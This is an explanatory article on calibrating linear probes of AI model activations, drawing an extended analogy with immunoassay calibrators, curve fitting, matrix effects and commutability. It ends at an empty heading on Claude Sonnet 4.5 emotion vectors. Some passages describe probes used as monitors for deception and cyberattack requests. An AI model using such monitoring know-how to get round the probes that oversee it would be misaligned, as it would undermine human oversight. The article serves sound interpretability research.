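# Using known reference inputs to calibrate linear probes of AI models

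## What a linear probe reads and why its score has no unit

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an AI model's internal numbers, used to measure how strongly a concept such as deception or anger is present in the text the model is processing. Probes need very little extra computation because the model already produces those numbers. Google uses probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

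A probe returns one number per text, the probe score. A higher score indicates more of the concept, or at least more confidence that it is present, but the score has no unit, so a 7 does not correspond to any known amount of the concept. Medical laboratories face a similar problem with immunoassays, tests in which antibodies bind a substance in a blood sample and produce a signal such as light. To learn how much signal a given amount of the substance produces, they run calibrators, which are samples of known content, alongside the patient's sample. The equivalent for a probe would be a reference input, an input with an assigned amount of the concept.

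### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers yields 80,000 activations, so anyone who builds a probe first has to choose which of them to read.

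Today's language models are nearly all transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original list for the token plus everything the layers so far have added. Csordás, Manning and Potts write out the steps inside one layer in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). With h for the residual stream at the layer's entrance, they are:

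- a = Attention(Norm(h)), and the layer adds a to h
- m = MLP(Norm(h + a)), and the layer adds m as well

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Norm rescales the list to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. This rescaling matters for the unit of a probe score.

### The probe and its weights

The formula for a linear probe is

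score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image-recognition networks and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points of a network. A text has many tokens, and a probe that scores each of them needs a rule for combining the results. Averaging is common, and so is taking the last token only.

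To find w, researchers collect two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such sets for deception from 306 true facts. Each fact, cut off before its end, appeared with the same wording in both sets, following an instruction that the assistant is honest in one set and deceptive in the other. They trained the probe only on the tokens of the fact, so that it could not simply pick up the word "deceptive" in the instruction.

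There are two usual ways to get from the sets of activations to w. Logistic regression converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and then adjusts w and b until that number comes as close as possible to 1 for the texts with the concept and to 0 for the others. The difference of means involves no such search. Average the activations of the texts with the concept, average those of the texts without it, and subtract:

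w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The two methods can give different directions for w even when they are fitted to the same texts. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why, with truth as the concept. Suppose a second feature also varies among the texts, and its direction in the activations partly overlaps with the direction of truth. Logistic regression tilts w away from the second feature because doing so separates the two sets more cleanly. The difference of means does not tilt, provided the second feature has the same average in both sets. Neither direction is a mistake, but they produce different scores for the same text.

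### An example by hand

In a simple example, a model's activations have only three numbers and the concept is anger. Two angry texts have the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), whose mean is (3, 2, 2). Two calm texts have the activations (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), whose mean is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the calm mean from the angry mean gives w = (2, 1, 1).

The mean angry activation then has w·h = 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, and the mean calm one has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Setting b = −7 puts zero halfway between them. A new text with activation (2, 1, 3) scores 4 + 1 + 3 − 7 = 1, slightly on the angry side. The last two columns of the table show the effect of other choices of w and b.

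| Text | Activation | w = (2, 1, 1), b = −7 | w and b times ten | w = (2, 1, 1), b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry 1 | (4, 1, 2) | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| Angry 2 | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| New text | (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Calm 1 | (1, 2, 0) | −3 | −30 | 4 |
| Calm 2 | (1, 0, 2) | −3 | −30 | 4 |

### Why the unit is arbitrary

All three versions of the probe rank the five texts identically, so a user who only wants to know which of two texts is angrier can use any of them. Nothing in the data favors (2, 1, 1) over (20, 10, 10). But how much angrier one text appears than another depends on the version. The first angry text scores twice as high as the second in the first version and 22 percent higher without the constant, so the doubled score doesn't show that the text is twice as angry.

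The ratios between score differences are the same in every column. The gap between the two angry texts is always two fifths of the gap between the second angry text and the calm ones. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but preserves the ratios between temperature differences. So a single probe at a single layer doesn't determine where zero is or how large a step is. It also doesn't determine whether equal steps in score are equal steps in anger, and no algebra on w and b can show whether they are.

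The usual measure of a probe, AUROC, hides all this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Bajwa and Poesio chose it because it depends only on the order of the scores. They point out that a threshold for one method of finding w does not carry over to the other, since their logistic-regression scores centre on zero and their raw difference-of-means scores do not.

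With logistic regression, the size of the scores can depend on arbitrary training choices. An activation has so many entries that some w often separates the two sets of texts perfectly. In that case, making w longer always fits the labels a little better, since it pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, under ordinary gradient descent, the direction of w then converges while its length grows without limit. In practice, researchers set the length by stopping the training or adding a penalty on large weights, so training for longer or with a weaker penalty gives larger scores for the same texts.

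The scale also changes from layer to layer. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the stream tends to grow with depth, and Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer in transformers of this design receives its input after Norm, so what it computes depends far more on the activation's direction than on its scale. A probe on the raw residual stream reads the activation before Norm, so scale directly affects its score. Doubling the new text's activation from (2, 1, 3) to (4, 2, 6) wouldn't change the numbers Norm passes to the next layer, but it would raise the probe score from 1 to 9 and make the text score as the angriest in the table.

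The same problem arises in steering, or injection, where researchers add a concept's vector to the activations and must decide how much to add. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) equalises the lengths of the vectors within a layer, but still treats the raw amount as not comparable across layers or models, so it reports the amount relative to the typical size of the residual stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does much the same, on the grounds that the stream also grows with the size of the model.

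Scaling w to length 1 removes one arbitrary choice, the scale of w, but makes the score depend on another, the coordinates used for the activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule that every score stays the same if the coordinates of the activations are changed by any invertible linear map and w is changed to match. In the example, recording the first entry of each activation in units half as large turns the first angry text into (8, 1, 2) and w into (1, 1, 1). The score w·h is still 11, but the length of w drops from about 2.4 to about 1.7. Scaling w to length 1 therefore gives that text a score of 6.4 in the new coordinates, compared with 4.5 in the old ones. Yao and colleagues accept that lengths inside one trained model are facts about that model, but they object to treating them as anything more general without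 checking that they hold across training runs.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracked four states, including wellbeing, interest and focus, through 100 conversations in each of eight models. Although it scaled each w to length 1, it standardised the scores within each model rather than comparing raw scores between models. Over ten turns, the wellbeing, interest and focus scores fell by an average of 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. The standard deviation is a unit of sorts, but it depends on the spread of scores in those 100 conversations, so the same change would have been a smaller number in a more varied set.

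### A yes or no, a probability, an amount

The missing unit hardly matters if the user only wants a yes-or-no answer from the probe. The user picks a threshold and acts on every text that scores above it. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a separate set of prompts by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless traffic. Multiplying every score and the threshold by ten would leave the decisions unchanged. A bigger problem for such a probe is a change of context, such as prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

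A user may instead want a probability, meaning the share of texts with a given score that have the concept. Logistic regression already returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number is often a poor estimate of this share. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four open models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. The probes ranked answers fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.775 on text in the style they were trained on. Their expected calibration error, however, was 0.341. To compute this error, one sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its share of positive cases. A probe whose predictions were all 90 percent but right only 56 percent of the time would have about this error.

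Probability calibration repairs this with a second, much smaller fit on texts the probe has not seen, each with a label of yes or no. Platt scaling, in the form that *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives, turns a score s into

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B))

and chooses the two numbers A and B to match the labels. (A comes out negative when higher scores go with the concept.) Isotonic regression drops the formula and fits whatever staircase follows the labels best, on the single condition that it never goes down as the score goes up. Mishra and colleagues cut the error to 0.135 with Platt scaling and to 0.234 with isotonic regression, which probably followed the quirks of a small sample too closely.

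Either method removes the arbitrary scale. Multiplying w and b by ten makes the fitted A one tenth as large and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the score still has no unit.

A fitted probability has a unit, but it measures how likely the text is to be angry, not how angry it is. Suppose that in the anger example the fit gives A = −1 and B = 0, on a set where half the texts are angry. The new text, with its score of 1, then has a 73 percent probability of being angry. If the probe is moved to a mailbox where one text in a hundred is angry, and angry and calm texts look the same as before, a correct refit gives the same text a probability of about 3 percent. The probability fell because anger is rarer in the mailbox, even though the text's words, its activation and the amount of anger in it, if there is one, are unchanged.

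Even within a single set of texts, a higher probability also doesn't always mean a larger amount. A chemist can be almost certain that a sample contains a hormone and find only a trace of it. Likewise, a probe may give a mildly but unmistakably irritated email a 99 percent probability of irritation, and a furious one in unusual language only 70 percent.

Probabilities can be well calibrated even when the score behind them is uninformative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports tests of four calibration methods, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on confidence scores from systems that interpret a model's activations. When the fitting and test samples came from a random split, all four methods brought the calibration error of almost every score close to zero, including the least informative scores. The methods are fitted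 to labeled samples, so when a score carries no information, they can assign every text the overall share of positives, which is perfectly calibrated.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression learn from yes-or-no labels, so they can only estimate how often the answer is yes. To estimate amounts, a fit would need inputs with known amounts. The question is whether reference inputs can do for a probe what calibrators do for an immunoassay. One answer is that they can, because inputs graded from none of the concept to a great deal of it would show how the score rises, and one could then use that curve to estimate how much of the concept an unknown text contains. A more cautious answer is that reference inputs can give a probe a reproducible unit, which would make scores from different layers or models comparable but would not measure how much of anything a text contains. The sceptical answer is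 that a probe has no fixed quantity to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that good calibration does not guarantee that equally acceptable models measure the same thing, which lends support to this view.

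## How immunoassay calibrators turn signal into concentration

Like the score of a linear probe, the colour or light signal from an immunoassay has no inherent unit. The same blood sample may read 1.55 today and 1.40 tomorrow because the antibody batch changed or the incubation was shorter. Laboratories can still report results in nanograms per millilitre because they use calibrators, which are samples of known concentration, to convert each run's readings into concentrations.

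### From antibody to signal

An antibody is a protein that binds one particular molecular shape. The analyte is the substance that the laboratory wants to measure. Immunoassays for proteins commonly use two antibodies that bind different parts of the analyte and hold it between them, which gives the format its name, the sandwich assay. It works like this:

1. The first antibody coats the wells of a plastic plate. A technician adds the sample, and the coating binds the analyte in it.
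2. A wash removes the rest of the sample.
3. The technician adds the second antibody, which carries an enzyme and attaches to the bound analyte.
4. Another wash removes any second antibody that found nothing to attach to.
5. The technician adds a chemical that the enzyme turns into a coloured or glowing product, and an instrument measures the colour or light.

More analyte means more enzyme in the well and a stronger signal. The hormone cortisol, like other small molecules, is too small to bind two antibodies at once, so its assays are usually competitive: cortisol in the sample competes with a labelled version for a limited supply of antibody, and the signal falls as the cortisol concentration rises. Calibration works the same way in both formats, except that the curve for a competitive assay slopes down.

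The signal is not proportional to the amount of analyte in either format. A sandwich assay gives some background signal even when the sample contains no analyte, because a little of the second antibody sticks to the plastic. At high concentrations, the antibodies' binding sites fill up and the signal levels off.

### Calibrators, controls and unknowns

To make calibrators, a laboratory starts with a blank, such as serum without the analyte, and adds known amounts of the pure analyte to portions of it, a step called spiking. Drug regulators share a guideline for such measurements, *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), known as M10, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). M10 covers drugs and their breakdown products in blood and other tissues, but not biomarkers, the body's own substances that doctors measure as signs of disease. Drugs are the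 easier case because the laboratory can obtain the exact substance it is measuring, ideally from the same manufacturing batch that the patients received.

Under M10, a run on an immunoassay contains:

- a blank, which stays out of the curve fit
- calibrators at six or more concentrations, spanning the range the laboratory intends to report
- control samples at a low, a medium and a high concentration, at least two of each
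- the unknowns, with controls before and after them

The laboratory knows what the controls contain but measures them like unknowns, to check whether the whole procedure gives the right answer. ICH asks the laboratory to dilute the controls separately from the calibrators, because a pipetting mistake in a shared dilution series would shift both by the same factor and the controls would still look correct. Each plate typically carries its own calibrators and controls.

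After the run, the laboratory converts each calibrator's signal back into a concentration and compares it with the known concentration. At least 75 percent of the calibrators, covering at least six concentrations, must fall within 20 percent of the true value, or within 25 percent at the two ends of the range. This is a weak check by itself, since the laboratory fitted the curve to those same samples, and the controls provide a stronger one. At least two thirds of the controls must fall within 20 percent of the true value, including at least half at each concentration. With six controls, two may fall outside that limit, but not both at the same concentration.

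### The curve and its inverse

The usual formula for the response curve is the four-parameter logistic:

y = D + (A − D) / (1 + (x/C)^B)

Here x is the concentration and y is the signal. A is the signal at zero concentration, D is the signal the curve approaches at very high concentrations, C is the concentration at which the signal is halfway between A and D, and B sets how steep the curve is. Software picks the four parameters that bring the curve closest to the calibrators. With only four calibrators, the curve would match the measurements exactly, including their errors, so a laboratory needs more than four to see whether the curve fits. Some assays have an asymmetric curve and need a fifth parameter.

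Suppose the fit gives A = 0.05, D = 2.05, C = 100 and B = 1, with concentrations in nanograms per millilitre. To find an unknown, the laboratory solves the formula for x, a step known as back-calculation:

x = C · ((A − D)/(y − D) − 1)^(1/B)

For a signal of 1.55, A − D is −2 and y − D is −0.5. Their ratio is 4, subtracting 1 leaves 3, and multiplying by 100 gives a concentration of 300.

The reliability of the estimated concentration depends on where the signal lies on the curve. The table shows how a signal that is 0.05 too high affects the estimate at six concentrations.

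| True concentration | Correct signal | Concentration found if the signal is 0.05 too high | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 13.1 | 31% |
| 30 | 0.51 | 34.4 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 110.5 | 11% |
| 300 | 1.55 | 344.4 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 1,417 | 42% |
| 3,000 | 1.99 | 13,678 | 356% |

In the middle of the curve, a signal error of 0.05 raises the estimated concentration from 100 to about 110. Near the plateau, the same error, from 1.95 to 2.00, raises it from 1,900 to 3,900. A signal of 2.05 or more can't be converted to a concentration because the curve never reaches that height. Near the bottom, an error from 0.10 to 0.15 causes a smaller change, but it still doubles the estimate from 2.6 to 5.3.

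### The quantifiable range

If 0.05 were a typical error for this assay, the laboratory could report concentrations from 30 to 300 with errors below 20 percent, but could not report 10 or 1,000 that accurately. Every immunoassay has such a quantifiable range, and *A Practical Guide to Immunoassay Method Validation* (Andreasson, Perret-Liaudet and colleagues, 2015) gives two ways to find it. In one, which finds only the lower limit, the laboratory measures 16 blanks, adds ten standard deviations to their mean signal, and back-calculates the concentration. If the blanks in the example averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit would be a signal of 0.15, or a concentration of 5.3.

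The other method gives both the lower and upper limits. The laboratory measures many very low and very high samples twice each and plots how much the paired results disagree, using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The assay's range is the span of concentrations where the CV stays below 20 percent for the great majority of samples. The two methods can give different lower limits for the same assay, because a signal may be well above the background and still vary too much to give a useful concentration.

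*Extending the dynamic range of biomarker quantification through molecular equalization* (Newman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports that protein concentrations in blood plasma span more than ten orders of magnitude, while typical detection methods cover three to four. Laboratories therefore dilute concentrated samples until the signal falls within range, then multiply the measured concentration by the dilution factor.

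Laboratories first have to notice that a sample is too strong, and the hook effect can prevent this. In some sandwich assays, a very large amount of analyte fills the binding sites of both antibodies separately, so few molecules are held between the two. The signal then falls as the concentration rises. A sample far above the range might give a signal of 1.55, and the laboratory would report a concentration of 300.

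To test for the hook effect, the laboratory spikes a sample far above the upper limit (Andreasson and colleagues suggest 100 to 1,000 times the limit, if possible) and measures it undiluted and at several dilutions. In the example, a sample that truly contains 300 would give a signal of about 0.51 after a tenfold dilution. If the diluted sample instead gave at least 1.55, the same as the undiluted reading, then the undiluted sample was in the range where signal falls as concentration rises.

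### Matrix effects

Back-calculation assumes that a signal of 1.55 from a patient's blood means the same concentration as 1.55 from a calibrator. But the blood also contains fats, salts, other proteins and perhaps medicines, which chemists call the matrix. A matrix effect is a change in signal caused by the matrix rather than the analyte.

Pang and Cowen (2017), in *A generic standard additions based method to determine endogenous analyte concentrations*, measured a calibration error in a cortisol assay. They made their calibrators in serum stripped of hormones with charcoal, then tested two reference sera, one from men and one from women, whose cortisol content was already known from a more exact method. The calibration curve gave concentrations that were 137 to 151 percent of the true values. Pang and Cowen suspect that the charcoal removed more than hormones, leaving the calibrators with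 a simpler matrix than ordinary serum. Controls in the same stripped serum could not have revealed the error because they would have shared the calibrators' matrix.

Sometimes the cause is a single component. *Variation in the Measurement of Anti-Müllerian Hormone* (Punchoo and Bhoora, 2021) describes an early kit for this hormone, which clinics use to assess how many eggs a woman's ovaries still hold. Complement proteins, part of the immune system, attached to the kit's first antibody and blocked the hormone from binding, so results were falsely low, especially in fresh samples. Diluting samples first helped, though it may have pushed results too high.

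Under M10, a laboratory tests for matrix effects by measuring blank samples from at least ten people, both as they are and with a known amount of analyte added. It also tests fatty samples, samples with burst red blood cells, and samples from at least five patients in any relevant disease group.

A blank is harder to obtain when the body makes the analyte itself, as with a hormone that doctors also give as a drug. ICH lists several alternatives. The laboratory can make calibrators in a substitute such as a salt solution or stripped serum, but this risks the mismatch that Pang and Cowen found. It can also spike ordinary serum and subtract the amount already there. With mass spectrometry, it can use a version of the analyte with heavier atoms, which the instrument can distinguish from the natural one.

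### Spike recovery and parallelism

Spike recovery tests whether an amount added to a real sample shows up in full:

recovery = (result after spiking − result before spiking) / amount added

If a laboratory measures 150 in a patient's serum, adds 100, and then measures 240, the recovery is 90 percent. Pang and Cowen give 80 to 120 percent as the usual acceptable range. *Analytical performance of a new automated chemiluminescent magnetic immunoassays* reports this test for three immune proteins in plasma from ten healthy donors, at three added amounts each. For one of the proteins, PD-1, average recovery was 107 or 108 percent at every level, and every donor's recovery was between 101 and 114 percent.

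The subtraction in the formula also hides any constant error. If the matrix adds 50 to every reading, both results rise by 50 and the recovery stays at 90 percent.

Parallelism tests the analyte already present in the patient's sample. The laboratory dilutes a strong sample in steps, reads each dilution's concentration from the calibration curve, and multiplies it by the dilution factor. If the sample follows the same curve as the calibrators, every dilution gives the same result. Another version compares the shapes of the curves directly. *Quantifying Huntingtin Protein in Human Cerebrospinal Fluid* used this version for the protein behind Huntington's disease, testing six pools of spinal fluid at eight dilutions each. After one pool with too few dilutions in the quantifiable range was excluded, the slopes of the remaining pools' curves agreed to within a CV of 20 percent.

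An assay can pass either test and fail the other. The cortisol assay passed the parallelism test because its sample curves ran parallel to the calibrators' curve. But they lay to one side of it, so every dilution would have given the same result, about 40 percent too high. Adding cortisol revealed the error, because the readings exceeded the true totals by roughly 40 percent at every added amount.

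*A quality evaluation strategy for residual host cell proteins* reports the opposite case. The assay measures traces of protein left in a drug by the cells that produced it. In one batch, the assay recovered between 99 and 117 percent of the spiked protein at five dilutions from 16-fold to 256-fold. But the calculated content of the batch, which should not change with dilution, rose from 456 to 773 nanograms per milligram over the same range. One likely reason is that the analyte is a mixture of many proteins, and the antibodies against some of them run short in the more concentrated samples.

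M10 allows a CV of up to 30 percent among the results of a dilution series, but warns that a series within this limit can still contain a trend. The host cell batch would be an example, since its five results have a CV of about 20 percent even though the last is 70 percent higher than the first.

Such failures are common outside drug testing. Newman and colleagues cite an earlier study that diluted patients' serum threefold and found that only 6 percent of the biomarkers changed in proportion. *Multicenter Analytical Validation of Aβ40 Immunoassays* compared six manufacturers' assays for a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease. Most performance measures were acceptable and similar between laboratories, but recovery was out of range in most experiments, and three laboratories found parallelism out of range.

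### Cross-reactivity

An antibody may also bind molecules that resemble the analyte. To test for this cross-reactivity, the laboratory adds the related molecules to blank samples, at the highest concentration it expects in patients, and checks that the signal stays below the quantifiable range. It then repeats the test with the analyte present. For a new drug, the related molecules are often not available yet, so ICH lets the laboratory complete this test later.

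For some analytes, it is not obvious which molecules an assay should measure. Anti-Müllerian hormone circulates as both an inactive precursor and an active cleaved form. Punchoo and Bhoora report that current assays detect both, so the total may overstate the amount of active hormone. Manufacturers use different antibodies and keep the details secret, and the proportions of the two forms may differ between diseases. Two assays can therefore give different results for the same patient even if each is perfectly calibrated for the mixture its antibodies bind.

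These are M10's limits for the tests on samples:

| Test | What the laboratory measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix effects | Blank and spiked samples from at least 10 people | In 80% of people, the blank is below the quantifiable range and the spiked sample is within 20% (25% at the lowest concentration) |
| Cross-reactivity | Samples with related molecules added | Below the quantifiable range without the analyte; within 25% with it |
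| Dilution and hook effect | A sample spiked above the range, at 3 or more dilutions | Mean within 20% after correction for dilution, with a CV of at most 20% |
| Parallelism, where the laboratory suspects interference | A strong patient sample at 3 or more dilutions | CV of at most 30% |
| Repeat measurement | 10% of the first 1,000 study samples and 5% of the rest, on another day | Two thirds of the repeats within 30% |

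ICH requires the repeat measurements because real samples may behave differently from spiked ones, for instance if a breakdown product turns back into the drug. But repeating the measurements would not reveal a matrix effect that is the same on both days.

### Traceability of the assigned values

A result can be no more accurate than the value assigned to the calibrator. For many assays, the manufacturer assigns that value by measuring the calibrator against another material. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the international standard ISO 17511:2020 requires traceability for medical tests, meaning an unbroken chain of value assignments from the patient's result up to the highest reference available. The patient's result depends on the calibrator in the kit, whose value depends on the manufacturer's in-house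 calibrator, which takes its value from a certified reference material. Ideally, the top of the chain is a reference procedure that measures the substance by an independent and more exact method.

For many proteins the chain stops short of that. The World Health Organization (WHO) reference preparation of anti-Müllerian hormone, for example, has an assigned content of 489 nanograms per ampoule. According to Punchoo and Bhoora, this number is the average from a selection of existing immunoassays, because no independent method was available. Calibrating every kit against the preparation could make their results agree more closely, but it could not show that 489 is right. More generally, Andreasson and colleagues note that without a certified reference material, an assay gives relative rather than absolute concentrations.

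### Commutability

Reference materials are usually processed, for example by freeze-drying or by adding protein grown in animal or insect cells. A chain of assignments that runs through such a material works only if the material behaves like patients' samples in every assay that relies on it, a property called commutability. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) explains that the same amount of analyte, whether in a commutable reference material or in routine samples, produces the same response in different measuring systems. Commutability always concerns a pair of procedures, so a material can be commutable between assays A and B but not between A and C.

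To test the reference material, the analyst measures it and a set of patients' samples with both procedures. In an older version of the test, the analyst plots the patients' results from one procedure against those from the other and draws the band that should contain 95 percent of such samples. The material passes if it falls inside the band. Linsinger and colleagues object that if the patients' results scatter widely, the band is so wide that almost any material passes. The newer version compares the average disagreement between the procedures for patients' samples with their disagreement for the material. The difference between the two, including its uncertainty, must stay within a limit chosen beforehand. If the uncertainty range includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. This was the most frequent outcome when Linsinger and colleagues applied the method to three blood materials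 for measuring metals.

A good reference material can greatly reduce disagreement between assays. Lyle, Budd and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, studied assays for soluble transferrin receptor, a blood protein that increases with iron deficiency. They sent samples from 20 people to the operators of eight assays and kept six assays for the analysis. For each assay, they calculated the median percentage difference from a common target across the 20 people. The highest and lowest medians differed by 208 percentage points. After the operators recalibrated all six assays with the WHO's material, the difference fell to 55.7 percentage points.

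Pools of ordinary human serum narrowed the gap more, to 13.8 points, or to 4.6 for pools prepared under a stricter protocol. Lyle and colleagues suspect that this is because the pools contain the natural protein, while the WHO's material contains a version grown in insect cells. But the comparison favors the pools, because Lyle and colleagues recalibrated to them by arithmetic, without rerunning the assays. They also took the pools' values from the average of three of the six assays, then judged the results against that same average. Because no reference procedure exists for this protein, the study measures agreement between assays and does not show which concentration is true. Even after recalibration, one assay's results still scattered widely from person to person, which a new calibrator cannot correct.

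With cardiac troponin I, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, the materials themselves were the problem. A national program in China sent the same commercial control samples to 418 laboratories to see how well their results agreed, and the assays differed by up to tenfold. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) then measured two of the controls on four major assays, along with 61 patient samples and several other materials.

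One of the controls measured 0.57 nanograms per millilitre on Beckman's Access assay and 6.87 on Abbott's Architect, a twelvefold difference. On patients' samples, Architect's results were only about 18 percent higher than Access's. The commercial controls failed the commutability test for all six pairs of assays, with biases from −83 percent to 944 percent. Pools of patients' serum passed for all six pairs, a purified human troponin preparation for two, and pig serum for none. The failures are stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues used the older, more lenient test.

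Most of the disagreement in the national program therefore came from the controls, not the assays. If the two manufacturers had used such a control as a common calibrator, adjusting their assays until both returned the same value for it, their patient results, which had nearly agreed, would have differed about tenfold.

Commutability can also change from one batch of a material to the next, even when the production process stays the same. Deprez and colleagues advise against comparing each new batch only with the one before it, because small differences could add up unnoticed over several batches.

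### Standard addition

Standard addition makes calibrators from the patient's own sample, which avoids the question of whether separate calibrators would behave like that sample. The analyst divides the sample into equal portions, leaves one as it is, adds known amounts of the analyte to the others, and measures them all. *(R)evolution of the Standard Addition Procedure for Immunoassays* (Conrad, Fechner and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a 1937 measurement of zinc.

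The calculation is short if the signal is proportional to the amount. *Evaluation of four different standard addition approaches* (Gössler, Hofer and Goessler, 2025) gives the signal as β(C₀ + x), where C₀ is the unknown amount, x is the added amount and β is the signal per unit amount. Plotted against x, the signal is a straight line with intercept βC₀ and slope β, so dividing the intercept by the slope gives C₀. The calculation uses no outside calibrator, so a change in β caused by the matrix doesn't affect the result.

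In the table below, a sample contains 15 units and the normal slope is 2. The columns show the sample with no matrix effect, with a matrix that halves the slope, and with a matrix that adds 10 to every signal.

| | No matrix effect | Slope halved | Offset of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, nothing added | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Signal, 10 units added | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Signal, 20 units added | 70 | 35 | 80 |
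| Slope found | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Result from ordinary calibrators | 15 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Result from standard addition | 15 | 15 | 20 |

When the matrix halves the slope, ordinary calibrators give half the true concentration, while standard addition gives the correct value. When the matrix adds an offset, both methods give 20 instead of the true 15. The added portions show how much the signal rises per unit of analyte, but the offset is the same in every portion, so it can't be distinguished from the analyte's signal. With true concentration C₀, slope β and offset o, the calculation returns C₀ + o/β, which here is 15 + 10/2.

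*Standard additions* (2009), a technical brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee, calls a changed slope a rotational effect and a changed offset a translational one. Standard addition does not correct the offset, and according to the brief, many textbooks wrongly omit this limitation. The analyst has to remove or measure the offset separately, for example with a blank that has the same matrix, but chemists often use standard addition because they have no such blank.

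The committee also advises that one added amount is enough if the response is known to be linear, and that it should ideally be at least five times the amount already in the sample. *From a glimpse into the key aspects of calibration and correlation* recommends comparing the slope within the sample with the slope from ordinary calibrators to find out whether standard addition is necessary. Standard addition doesn't always remove the whole error. When *Calibration Strategies for Correcting Matrix Effects in ICP-MS Multi-Element Analysis* used it on a certified reference material, the result for cadmium fell within its certified range. The results for arsenic and selenium were closer to their certified ranges than with ordinary calibrators, but still outside them.

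Standard addition assumes a linear response that starts from zero, but an immunoassay's curve bends and doesn't start from zero. M10 therefore allows the method only where the response is linear. Pang and Cowen adapted it for curved responses. They guess the unknown amount, add it to each known addition, and plot the logarithm of the signal against the logarithm of the total. If the guess is right, part of the curve is nearly straight, so a computer can try guesses until the points lie as close to a line as possible. With eleven additions per sample, this gave 107 and 112 percent of the true cortisol in the two reference sera, compared with 137 to 151 percent from the calibrators. However, the result is sensitive to the choice of additions. With four closely spaced points, it was 59 percent of the true value for one serum and more than 200 percent for the other.

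Conrad and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the signal with a function that makes the whole curve straight. Scale the signal of a competitive assay so that it runs from 1 with no analyte to 0 with an unlimited amount. The four-parameter logistic then becomes y = 1/(1 + (x/C)^B), and rearranging it gives

ln(y/(1 − y)) = B·ln C − B·ln x

This is exactly linear in ln x if x is the true total. In a test with 3.0 micrograms of testosterone per litre, the new method gave 3.5 and Pang and Cowen's gave 7.0. Recoveries ranged from 70 to 118 percent across samples in salt solution, saliva, milk and serum.

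The scaling depends on knowing both ends of the curve. Conrad and colleagues set the bottom by measuring each matrix without antibody and subtracting that background from every signal. They set the top by separately measuring antibody without testosterone.

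## The case for calibrating probes with graded inputs

Researchers can calibrate a probe as they would an immunoassay, by measuring its response to known inputs. They write a prompt that contains a number, change only that number, and record the probe score each time. If the score rises smoothly, the results form a response curve, which they can use to convert a new score back into a number. Suppose a fear probe returns 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for prompts in which a user has swallowed 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller. A similar prompt that scores 0.03 would correspond to about 3,000 milligrams.

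The arbitrary choices in a probe cancel out in this calculation. Multiplying w by ten multiplies every score by ten, including the unknown's, so the answer is still 3,000. Moving the probe to another layer changes the curve but not the unit, because every layer's curve converts scores to milligrams. The curve doesn't have to be straight, but it must give each amount a different score. As with an immunoassay, it's enough to measure the curve without explaining its shape.

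Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, already describes one set of probes as rulers for how much of an emotion concept a model represents. The probes come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study contains the best-known example of graded inputs changing a probe score.

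### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

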